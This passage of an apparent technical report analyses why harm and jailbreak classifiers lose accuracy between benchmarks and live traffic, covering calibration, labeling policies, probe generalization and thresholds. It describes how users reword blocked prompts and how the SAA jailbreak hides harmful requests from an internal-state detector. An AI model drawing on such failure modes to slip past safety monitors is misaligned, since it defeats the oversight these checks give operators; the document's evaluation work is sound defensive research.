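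Choosing the factor by the average score leaves the scores alone when a different mix of prompts fully explains the new prevalence. The prior-odds formula from the section on prevalence would change them anyway. Both methods give a factor of 1/51 in the second example. In the first example, prevalence fell from 34% to 5%, so the formula would wrongly divide the odds by almost 10, although the scores were already right on average. The corrected scores would predict only 97 harmful prompts instead of 500, and the model-based AUC would be 0.879. Almost the whole fall to 0.70 would then seem to come from a changed link.

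Matching the average also meets the extra condition in the proof by Sadatsafavi and colleagues. So if the ROC and model-based curves coincide after the second step, the corrected scores are calibrated in deployment, apart from sampling error.

Using a single factor to correct every score is still an approximation, because the odds of harm may have fallen tenfold at one score and not at all at another. An evaluator with labeled deployment cases can test this assumption by comparing each corrected score with the share of harmful cases at that score. Steingrimsson and colleagues can't test their version of it because they have no outcomes from the target population.

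Flores and colleagues separated similar effects for accuracy instead of the AUC. They compared predictions of death in hospital for African American and Caucasian patients, and split the difference in accuracy into a part due to the groups' different death rates and a part that remains when the death rates are the same. The AUC was noticeably higher for the African American patients, but the predictions for them were badly miscalibrated.

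### Overconfident scores

Most guard models need the first step. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and how often those verdicts are right. The average error for classifying prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Llama Guard. Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident. The exceptions were MD-Judge and two Aegis Guard models.

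Overconfidence inflates the model-based AUC. Suppose the classifier in the first example ranked prompts as before but doubled the log odds of every score, so that 0.02, 0.2 and 0.8 became 0.0004, 0.06 and 0.94. An evaluator who skipped only the first step would get a model-based AUC of 0.95 in deployment instead of 0.79. They would conclude that live traffic is easier to classify than the benchmark, when it is harder.

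The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a number, the temperature, fitted on labeled data. A temperature of 2 would undo the doubling. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, fitted temperatures of 2.7 to 9.0 for six general-purpose language models that classified content as safe or unsafe, so their overconfidence was greater than in this example. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also found that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma tended to be overconfident and that temperature scaling helped.

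These results show that overconfidence is easy to correct when the evaluator has labeled cases from the same source. Hu pooled items from seven benchmarks, fitted each temperature on one half and tested it on the other. This tests the first step on a benchmark but gives little evidence of whether the correction would still work on live traffic. About half of Hu's items are harmful, so even scores perfectly calibrated on them would need the second step before use on ordinary traffic.

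Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming wording, and then applied it to other benchmarks. For prompts, this barely reduced the average error, which stayed at 16.1% for Llama Guard 3 and fell from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix dataset worked better on that dataset's own test prompts. It lowered Llama Guard 3's error from 20.5% to 16.4%, while the XSTest temperature lowered it only to 20.4%.

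One reason may be that the benchmarks differ in prevalence. Harmful prompts make up 13% of the ToxicChat test set and 100% of SimpleSafetyTests. Even if nothing else differed, scores calibrated for one would be miscalibrated for the other. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5, while a change in prevalence moves them all in the same direction. The first step therefore needs a more flexible curve, such as a logistic regression on the score, which can also shift all the log odds by a constant.

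A low calibration error can also be misleading, because studies of guard models usually calculate it from confidence in the verdict, while the method needs the probability of harm. Suppose 100 prompts score 0.9 and 80 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.1 and none are harmful. The classifier has 90% confidence in each of the 200 verdicts and 180 are correct, so its calibration error is zero. But both scores overstate the probability of harm by 10 percentage points.

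*ConformalGuard* (2026) also warns that a fitted temperature can overfit its validation data, and that some language models produce only a handful of distinct scores, which leaves little to recalibrate. Having few scores is less serious for this method, because with three distinct scores, as in the examples here, an evaluator can count the harmful cases at each one. The classifier still can't rank cases with the same score, but its observed AUC already reflects that.

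Developers still need the calibration step even if they choose the classifier that ranks best. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with several others. Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking performance, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, but its calibration error was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard.

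LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely it would be if it were safe. It then converts the ratio of the two into a probability, explicitly assuming that unsafe and safe texts are equally common. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the real proportions are often unknown. Where harm is rare, these probabilities need the second step.

The best evidence on whether calibration holds when the dataset changes comes from a related problem. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, set out to estimate how often a guard is right on traffic that nobody may read for privacy reasons. They trained separate models on 12 public datasets at a time to predict whether each of a guard's decisions was correct, then tested them on a thirteenth. The best calibration error was 0.206, for a model that still ranked decisions fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78.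 Faulkner and colleagues conclude that these models' scores can help decide which decisions need a second look, but operators should not read them as estimates of accuracy in production.

Their models predict errors rather than harm, but the result suggests that a model-based AUC calculated from live scores with a benchmark's calibration could be quite inaccurate. When it disagrees with the observed AUC, part of the gap may exist because the calibration curve never fit live traffic. The method can still be used with an overconfident classifier. The evaluator can correct the overconfidence on the benchmark, but can't assume that the same correction will hold in deployment.

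### Different policies on what counts as harm

The method fails if the benchmark and deployment labels follow different policies. Suppose the company's users send the same 3,000 prompts as the benchmark in the first example, and the classifier gives them the same scores. The company, however, permits 300 of the 800 harmful prompts at the highest score, perhaps because they are security questions that its customers need to ask.

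The AUC is 0.886 under the benchmark's policy and 0.792 under the company's. The whole difference comes from the labels, since the traffic is identical and the classifier has not become worse at the task it was built for. But prevalence has fallen from 34% to 24%, so the second step lowers all the odds and the model-based AUC becomes 0.872. An evaluator would therefore attribute 0.014 of the fall to case mix and 0.080 to a changed link between score and harm.

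Public benchmarks often have different policies. The seven in Hu's collection cover, among other things, harmful replies, immoral actions, offensive dialogue and hostile statements about social groups. Hu converted all their labels into "flag" or "do not flag" but kept each benchmark's definition of unsafe. When two language models relabeled 150 items under the original policies, their labels mostly matched the converted ones. This supports the conversion but doesn't show that the seven policies are consistent with one another.

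Guard models also have their own policies. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the model missed 50% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, including most of those from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories of harm. Presumably, ShieldGemma's policy allows many of the items it missed. Liu and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their study because it checks one policy at a time, which doesn't fit benchmarks that combine many policies.

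An evaluator can repair the method by relabeling the benchmark, or a random sample of it, under the deployment policy before the first step. In the example, this gives a benchmark AUC of 0.792. The calibrated value of the highest score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the model-based AUC matches the observed one. The difference between the old and new benchmark AUCs is the effect of the policy. Relabeling works only if the benchmark includes the information the deployment policy depends on, such as who sent the prompt.

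### Users who respond to the classifier

People who want forbidden help may change their wording to get past a classifier, whereas patients don't change their symptoms to get past a hospital's risk model. The case mix in deployment therefore depends partly on the classifier itself.

Suppose live traffic looks as it did in the first example when the scores were right, with an AUC of 0.794. The company then starts blocking prompts that score 0.8. Half of the 160 people who wrote the harmful prompts at that score reword them until they score 0.02, and nobody else changes anything. The observed AUC falls to 0.709.

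After the second step, the model-based AUC is 0.756. The method therefore attributes 0.038 of the fall to case mix and 0.047 to a changed link, although the same 80 people caused both. The first part arises because fewer prompts now have a high score, and the second because 2.9% of the prompts that score 0.02 are now harmful, up from 2%. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't separate a population change unrelated to the classifier from a weakness of the classifier. These users moved into the low-scoring group because the classifier fails to recognize their new wording.

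Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find. The closest parallel is in AI training. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied automatic checkers that score a language model's output. In one experiment, the model solved school mathematics problems, and a checker scored whether each answer was in the required format. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and properly formatted.

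As the model trained, it learned the format, and the share of unsuccessful answers in the right format rose from 16% to 96%. Cieślak and Łubiński found that the checker's AUC for separating successes from all failures fell from 0.92 to 0.51, while its AUC for separating successes from badly formatted answers hardly changed, from 0.997 to 0.995. Training had removed almost all the failures that the checker could detect, and nearly all the remaining ones were wrong answers in the right format, which it was not designed to detect.

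Blocking could have a similar effect on harmful prompts by removing the plain ones and leaving the disguised ones. But the parallel is loose, because training pushes a model steadily towards a higher reward, whereas users may give up, move to another service or share a trick that works. Harm classifiers are also supposed to catch disguised weapons requests, so a low AUC on such prompts is a real failure, unlike the format checker's low AUC.

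Cieślak and Łubiński also warn against retraining a checker only on recent output, because it can lose the ability to recognize a kind of failure that has nearly disappeared from the data. In their experiments on electrocardiograms, keeping those failures in the training data prevented this loss. A company that retrained its harm classifier only on current traffic might likewise make it worse at detecting blatant requests that users have learned not to send. Users could then go back to sending them.

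A company can look for the effect of adaptation by running a new classifier silently before it blocks anything. Users can't respond to a classifier that has no visible effect, so this traffic shows the case mix without its influence. If the company labels samples from before and after blocking begins, the difference between them includes the users' response and anything else that changed in the meantime. The analysis should also account for repeated attempts, because one person who rewords a request 30 times adds 30 harmful cases that aren't independent evidence about the classifier.

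### Text has no short list of predictors

A medical model may use about ten characteristics, and researchers can check whether patients who share them have the same risk in two hospitals. A prompt has no such list of characteristics. The basic method of Steingrimsson and colleagues requires that cases with the same characteristics have the same chance of the outcome in both populations, and that every combination of characteristics in the target population be possible in the original data. It is hard to meet both conditions with text.

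If the characteristic is the whole prompt, the first condition is plausible for a policy label, because the same text under the same policy should get the same label. But the second condition fails in practice, since most live prompts appear in no benchmark. If the characteristic is only the score, the second condition is easy to meet because the benchmark usually covers the full range of scores, but the first is doubtful because very different prompts can share a score.

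The highest-scoring row in the first example could have arisen this way. Suppose that on the benchmark, three quarters of the prompts scored 0.8 are explicit requests (95% harmful) and one quarter are technical questions (35% harmful). If deployment reverses the proportions, the harmful share at that score falls from 80% to 50%. The method would count this as a changed link between score and harm, although only the case mix changed. The method therefore attributes to case mix only the part of a fall in performance that comes from changes in how common each score is.

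A partial remedy is to sort prompts into kinds and calibrate the scores separately for each kind. In this example, the evaluator would use 0.95 for explicit requests and 0.35 for technical questions, and would correctly expect half of the live prompts at that score to be harmful. Steingrimsson and colleagues' formula allows this, because one model can rank the cases while another supplies their probabilities:

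expected AUC = Σ mᵢ(1 − mⱼ) · [sᵢ > sⱼ] / Σ mᵢ(1 − mⱼ).

Here s is the classifier's original score, m is the separately estimated probability of harm, and the sums run over all pairs of deployment cases. As before, the bracket counts a tie as one half.

The evaluator has to rank the prompts by their original scores. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* points out that rescaling the scores separately within each group can change the order of cases from different groups, which can change the overall AUC. An AUC computed from the new probabilities would therefore measure a different classifier from the one in use.

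Sorting prompts into kinds helps only with kinds that the benchmark contains. If a new jailbreak isn't in the benchmark, the evaluator has no evidence for estimating how often prompts of that kind are harmful and has to label live examples.

Two of the medical tools from the previous section also become less informative for text. A membership model could probably tell benchmark prompts from live ones almost perfectly by their length, formatting or topic. Its high AUC would show that the samples differ, but not whether the differences affect the classifier. The equivalent of refitting a medical model is to retrain the guard model on some labeled deployment cases and test it on others. If the AUC recovers, the text contained enough information and the old classifier was using it badly. If it doesn't, some harmful and harmless prompts may be impossible to tell apart by their text, or the retraining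 data may have included too few harmful examples.

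## Does the AUC of harm classifiers hold up on datasets they were not built on?

In most published tests, the AUC of harm classifiers does not hold up on new datasets. Classifiers that rank cases almost perfectly on data like their training data do noticeably worse, and some do no better than chance.

AUC can fall on a new dataset because the case mix or the labeling rules differ. It can also fall because the classifier learned misleading cues, which work on its training data but fail on unfamiliar text that a better classifier would rank correctly. The method in the previous section can't distinguish different labeling rules from misleading cues, because both change the link between score and harm. Most of the studies below also lack the data to distinguish them.

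### Leaving one dataset out

*When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026) measures the drop in AUC for activation probes, which are logistic regressions on a language model's internal state at the end of the user's message. It uses the benchmark from the first section, which has 17 datasets after two were merged. The benchmark's malicious samples include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password.

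In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator mixes all the samples, trains the probe on four fifths of them and tests it on the rest, so the probe has trained on other samples from every dataset in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The evaluator trains the probe on 16 of the 17 datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset.

| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
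|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The AUC falls by 0.080 to 0.165. For Llama, the probe misranks 88 of every 1,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, up from 4.

Case mix can't explain this fall, because both procedures test on the same prompts and differ only in their training data. Part of the fall may come from labels, since the definition of malicious differs between datasets. Mosscap, for example, consists of attempts to obtain a secret password, and a probe trained on the other datasets may never have learned to classify such requests as malicious. Separating the effect of inconsistent labels from that of misleading cues would require relabeling a sample of every dataset under one policy.

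Another part of the fall may come from how the AUC is calculated. The leave-one-dataset-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives generally lower scores than another, pairs with one example from each probe's dataset can be ranked in the wrong order, even when each probe ranks its held-out dataset well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so the scores were probably not on a common scale.

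An AUC within a single dataset avoids this problem, but only the six datasets with both classes have one. Under leave-one-dataset-out testing on Llama, these AUCs ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA, a collection of indirect prompt injections, to 0.994 for SafeGuard. Case mix could explain some of this spread, because some datasets are harder. To find out, we would need the AUC that a probe reaches on each dataset after training on other samples from the same dataset.

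The paper reports that comparison only for accuracy, at a threshold of 0.5. On the jayavibhav dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included that source and 69.1% when it didn't. On SafeGuard, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The jayavibhav prompts are therefore not hard in themselves, but accuracy can't show whether the classifier ranked them poorly or its scores shifted relative to the threshold.

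Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overestimate performance when a similar dataset remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The Llama probe caught 71.1% of their prompts when one dataset was left out at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out. Leaving out whole categories in this way lowered the pooled AUC by a further 0.028.

### How a pooled AUC can reward recognizing the dataset

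Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so a probe that recognizes one of them can label its prompts correctly. A classifier that could only recognize datasets would give every prompt a score equal to the malicious share of its dataset, which is 1 for AdvBench, 0.95 for BIPIA, 0.30 for SafeGuard and 0 for a collection of Enron emails. Within any one dataset, all its scores would be tied and its AUC would be 0.5. But its pooled AUC, calculated from the sizes and malicious shares of the 17 datasets, would be about 0.974.

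The pooled AUC is high because about 98% of harmful-harmless pairs combine prompts from different datasets. If we treat the datasets as strata, the pooled AUC is a weighted average over pairs of strata, and the pairs within a single dataset, which test for harm, have almost no weight. This imaginary classifier would beat all four real probes under leave-one-dataset-out testing but would be useless on live traffic.

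The dataset a prompt came from is also easy to identify. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained a separate classifier to do this. It was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's raw internal state, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the internal state as a long list of mostly inactive features. The paper also looked for dataset shortcuts, which are features whose value to the harm classifier depends on which datasets are in its training data. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out. The share counted as shortcuts ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on how large a loss was required.

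The evidence that these shortcuts cause the fall in AUC is weaker. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.001, probably because other features carry the same information, and the paper does not claim that they are the cause. Removing the 16 directions in the internal state that best identify the dataset should have helped the probe generalize if those directions held only irrelevant information, but average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, with a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset and a loss of 34.4 on another. Information about the dataset and information about harm seem to overlap, which may be why none of the seven remedies in the paper closed the gap.

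Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what probes learn. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in harmful prompts but keep the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

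These false alarms arose because the probes had learned the phrasing typical of harmful datasets. Neither case mix nor labels can explain them, since a question about bread is harmless under any policy. But Wang and colleagues report accuracy, not AUC. A probe could flag both the bomb prompt and the bread prompt and still score the bomb prompt higher. Calculating an AUC on the original prompts against their harmless versions would show whether it does.

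### Changing only the harmful prompts

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a later study by the same research group, makes the role of case mix easier to see. It also left out one dataset at a time, but it ranked the harmful prompts of each dataset against the same pool of harmless ones, so the differences between datasets can't come from the harmless prompts.

They also tested whether a short instruction after the user's message helps the probe. One version asks the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and a neutral version only asks it to read the message carefully. The table gives the AUC on Llama-3.1-8B for five of the nine harmful sets:

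| Harmful prompts from | No instruction | Neutral instruction | Instruction to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.800 | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| HarmBench | 0.809 | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| Mosscap | 0.828 | 0.634 | 0.839 |
| SafeGuard | 0.971 | 0.961 | 0.977 |
| AdvBench | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.996 |

With a fixed harmless pool, the AUC for any mix of the harmful sets is a weighted average of their separate AUCs. Without an instruction, an equal mix of all nine sets gives an AUC of about 0.90. If a service received only harmful prompts like AdvBench's, the AUC would be 0.98; if it received only harmful prompts like those in deepset and HarmBench, the AUC would be about 0.80. A change in the mix could therefore move the AUC by 0.18 even if the probe's AUC on each set stayed the same.

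The AUC on HarmBench could be low because its prompts are harder to tell from harmless ones or because the probe handles them badly. The probe is at least part of the problem, since the instruction to classify raised the AUC from 0.809 to 0.911 on the same prompts and labels. The model's internal state could therefore support a better ranking than the original probe achieved. Training a probe on half of HarmBench and testing it on the other half would show how much further the AUC could rise.

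The average gain over the nine sets was 0.038 on Llama, 0.032 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 on Qwen3.5-9B, which had less room for improvement. An instruction to sort the input into meaningless classes A and B gave almost the same gain on Llama, so asking the model to classify seems to matter more for the ranking than the names of the classes. David and Fomin caution that differences between instructions are more reliable than the absolute AUCs, because the scores come from separately trained probes and may be on different scales.

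### From short inputs to long ones

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that a change in input length hurt the probes' performance most. They trained most of the probes on short inputs only. They made long test inputs by combining short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

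| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe averages over all tokens, so a short harmful passage hardly affects the score of a very long input. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the rest of a long input can still dilute the signal. MultiMax uses the highest value of any token. This catches nearly all the long attacks, but it also increases false alarms, because a long harmless input has more chances to contain a high value. The rolling attention probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which largely avoids both problems.

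The new design recovered most of the lost performance without any new data. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

The probes missed the long attacks because a familiar kind of request appeared in an unfamiliar setting. Different labels can't explain the misses, because a harmful request stays harmful whatever code surrounds it. A change in the mix of short prompts can't explain them either, because none of those prompts were nearly as long.

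These error rates are for a fixed threshold, so it is less clear whether the classifiers failed to rank harmful inputs above harmless ones. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks but also flagged none of the long harmless inputs. Its scores may have dropped for all long inputs while staying higher for the harmful ones. An AUC for long inputs alone would settle this, but Kramár and colleagues don't report one for their cyberattack data.

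On public datasets about topics such as ethics and news, where the test cases resembled the training cases, the attention probe and the rolling attention probe both had a median AUC of about 0.98. A developer choosing between them could not have told from these AUCs that one misses 88% of long attacks and the other misses 3%.

Other shifts were harder to repair. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those in an adaptive red-teaming set, where another model had rewritten the requests. The ordinary attention probe missed 36% and 43%. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks among 3,175 examples, so adding more might help. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization needs both a suitable design and varied training data. They also suspect that labeling errors explain some of the remaining mistakes. Experts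 could check this by relabeling a sample of the missed attacks.

### When the ranking itself collapses

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes a shifted threshold from a failed ranking in probes on two models that take both images and text. With such inputs, harm often depends on the combination of image and text. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but harmful if the food is spoiled.

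Public benchmarks often don't require a classifier to combine the image with the request. In MSSBench, each of the 578 photographs appears with more than one request, but its label is the same for every request. Probes that used only the image reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.90 on new photographs from MSSBench and a similar benchmark, VSCBench. In a third benchmark, simple color statistics separated the two classes perfectly.

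Zhang and colleagues also built a test that rules out such shortcuts. Each group of four cases pairs a safe scene and a hazardous scene with a request to describe the scene and a request to act. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A classifier that uses only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. Probes that had access to both ranked it first in 95.8% of groups on one model and 93.0% on the other. The models' internal states therefore contain the necessary information, but a probe can score well on the public benchmarks without using it.

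The researchers then trained probes on MSSBench or VSCBench and tested them on the other benchmark. With the old threshold, the false positive rate reached up to 79.5% instead of the intended 5%. A new threshold, set on harmless cases from the new benchmark, brought the rate back to about 5%. But the probes then caught on average only 6.4% to 14.4% of the harmful cases, compared with 5% for random scores. Even the best possible threshold, chosen with the test labels, raised this to at most 14.8%.

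The probes' AUC on the new benchmark was between 0.48 and 0.67, so they ranked harmful cases above harmless ones little better than chance, and sometimes worse. Recalibration could not fix this because it only changes which point on the ROC curve the operator uses, and the whole curve was poor.

Probes trained on the target benchmark had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.98. The highest of these are inflated, because more than half of the MSSBench cases shared a photograph with the training data. On new photographs the AUC was 0.88 to 0.90, still far above that of the transferred probes. Another probe on the same model therefore ranked the cases well, so their difficulty can't explain most of the transferred probes' drop in AUC. This comparison serves the same purpose as the refitted AUC in medicine.

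Zhang and colleagues think each probe learned image cues specific to its benchmark. Different labeling rules could also have contributed. Relabeling a sample from both benchmarks under one written policy would show how often the labels conflict.

### Drops in F1

Several other studies report the F1 score instead of the AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the harmful and harmless classes. Both measures depend on the threshold and the prevalence, so they can fall while the ROC curve stays the same. For example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, macro F1 is 0.90 at a prevalence of 50% but 0.71 at 5%.

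*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports results from a competition to classify the reasoning of AI systems as safe or unsafe. A classifier based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.834 on validation data but only 0.448 on the test set. The training texts were in a single language and typically 8,000 to 12,000 characters long, while the test texts were in more than 15 languages and averaged 424 characters.

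Condrey argues that validation on familiar data favors features that stop working elsewhere, and states that the model with the best validation score had the worst test score. The paper's results don't quite support the second claim, because two weaker methods scored 0.362 and 0.350 on the test set. We also can't tell from the published figures whether case mix, labels or the classifier caused the drop. To find out, we would need the scores themselves, the share of unsafe texts in each set, and separate results by language and length.

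*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a detector called HERALD, whose F1 fell by 4 to 8 points on harm datasets other than the one it was trained on.

Classifiers that predate today's probes also did worse on datasets they were not built on. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to the chatbot Vicuna, about 7% of them toxic. They trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on some of these prompts. Training on Jigsaw, an earlier toxicity dataset, gave an F1 of 28%, and training on six earlier datasets combined gave 43%. Training on other ToxicChat prompts gave 72%.

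Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of text. People on social media tend to state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, which can hide the toxicity. But the older datasets also had their own definitions of toxicity, so the labels may have contributed. Relabeling some of the older data under ToxicChat's definition would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the text.

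One of their results suggests that a classifier can still rank prompts well in a new domain even when its decisions are poor. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, caught only 2.7% of toxic prompts at its recommended threshold of 0.7. To reduce the annotators' workload, the researchers also used it with a threshold of about 0.04 to set aside prompts that were almost certainly harmless. That threshold missed only one of 48 toxic prompts in a trial, and it later removed about 60% of the prompts. These figures imply a TPR of about 98% at an FPR of about 34%. If the ROC curve has the usual bowed shape, the AUC is at least about 0.8, although this is a rough estimate because the trial had only 48 toxic prompts.

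## Why can a harm classifier with a high AUC fail at the threshold in use?

Perspective, the toxicity classifier from the previous section, seemed to rank prompts fairly well but missed almost all the toxic ones at its recommended threshold. This can happen because the AUC averages over the whole ROC curve, while a deployed classifier uses one threshold, which is one point on that curve.

The AUC equals the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of 1% uses only the leftmost 1% of the curve, which contributes at most 0.01 to the area. Suppose a classifier gives every harmful prompt the same score and 1.5% of harmless prompts score higher. Its AUC is 0.985, but at an FPR of 1% it catches no harmful prompts. Another classifier might score 60% of harmful prompts above every harmless one and rank the rest no better than chance. Its AUC is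 0.80, but it catches 60% of harmful prompts with almost no false alarms.

A classifier with a TPR of T at an FPR of α can have an AUC as high as 1 − α(1 − T). For α = 0.01 and T = 0, this maximum is 0.99, so only an AUC above 0.99 guarantees any detection at an FPR of 1%.

### The four strata at a fixed threshold

The invented classifier with four strata had mean scores of 0 for everyday harmless prompts, 2 for sensitive but harmless ones, 2.5 for veiled harmful ones and 4 for blatant harmful ones. If its developer sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of the harmless prompts in the easy benchmark, the threshold is about 3.31. At that threshold, it flags 76% of blatant harmful prompts, 21% of veiled harmful ones, 9.6% of sensitive but harmless ones and 0.05% of everyday harmless ones.

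These four rates stay the same when the developer carries the threshold to another service, but the overall TPR and FPR change with the mix:

| | Easy benchmark | General traffic | Specialist service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.984 | 0.963 | 0.832 |
| FPR at the benchmark's threshold | 1.0% | 0.24% | 4.8% |
| TPR at the benchmark's threshold | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Threshold that gives an FPR of 1% | 3.31 | 2.60 | 4.05 |
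| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

On general traffic, the AUC is only 0.021 lower than on the benchmark, but the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches (the TPR) falls from 0.70 to 0.32. The operator can recover part of that loss by lowering the threshold to 2.60, which raises the TPR to 0.55. The classifier then still flags only 1% of harmless prompts, because few of them are sensitive questions. The rest of the loss comes from the larger share of veiled requests.

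The specialist service has the opposite problem, because at the benchmark's threshold the classifier flags almost five times as many harmless prompts as the developer intended. Raising the threshold to 4.05 fixes this, but the TPR falls to 0.14 because only 6% of veiled requests score that high.

A threshold set on a difficult benchmark has the opposite problem and is too high for general traffic. On the hard benchmark from the earlier example, an FPR of 1% requires a threshold of 4.24. On general traffic, that threshold would give an FPR of 0.03% and a TPR of only 0.11. A lower threshold would give the intended FPR of 1% and a TPR of 0.55.

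### Thresholds from curated prompts

The same thing happens with real detectors. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's internal states with those of 1,600 reference prompts, GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect analyzes hidden states, and the fourth is a linear probe. They added a baseline filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. They ran all five on 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve families of published jailbreak attacks.

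They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had sent to a chatbot. MTK's FPR was 11.6% on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. The other detectors' FPRs usually exceeded 5% too. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, the FPR was too high in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model.

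A threshold set on only 200 prompts will have some error, but chance would rarely push the FPR above about 9%. The FPR was lower when the researchers set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Familiarity may be part of the explanation for MTK and the probe, because some of the harmless prompts they used for reference or training also came from Dolly. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

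A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better than it is. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2, averaged over the twelve families. After the researchers reset the threshold on ToxicChat prompts, MTK caught 57.0% at an FPR of 5.4%. A developer who had tested only on curated prompts would have expected to catch 96.5% at that FPR.

Resetting a threshold works only if the scores differ. *Parallax* (2026) describes a prompt-injection classifier that screened 50 legitimate actions by an AI agent, such as writing files and sending email. It wrongly flagged 14 of them, all with a confidence of 1.00. The paper attributes this to the classifier having learned from the text of injection attacks rather than from descriptions of actions. Raising the threshold can't separate these 14 actions from attacks because their scores are already at the maximum. The developers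 passed the affected types of action to a second evaluator that considers the context, and the system then blocked none of the 50.

### High AUC, low detection

Tehabsim and colleagues found that, with thresholds reset on real users' prompts, MTK ranked some attack families well but rarely caught them. For one family, SAA, the AUC was 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3, but at a nominal FPR of 5%, MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3. If the scores in both classes had been normally distributed with equal variance, these AUCs would correspond to TPRs of about 72% and 63% at that FPR.

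SAA prompts on Llama-2 come close to the hypothetical case in which every attack has the same score. When the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR jumps from 11.4% to 100%. The attacks' scores are clustered just below the threshold, and about 6% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUC is still 0.94, but an operator whose FPR limit is 5% would catch at most 11.4% of the attacks.

The researchers also applied SAA to 850 harmful requests, and MTK caught 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed the text that SAA adds and kept the rest of the prompt, MTK caught 93.5% and 96.9%. So on these two models, the added text hid requests that MTK would otherwise have caught.

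For 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a language model, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20% at a nominal FPR of 5%. Leaving out SAA reduces that number to nine.

At a nominal FPR of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The table compares MTK with the linear probe, averaged over the twelve families:

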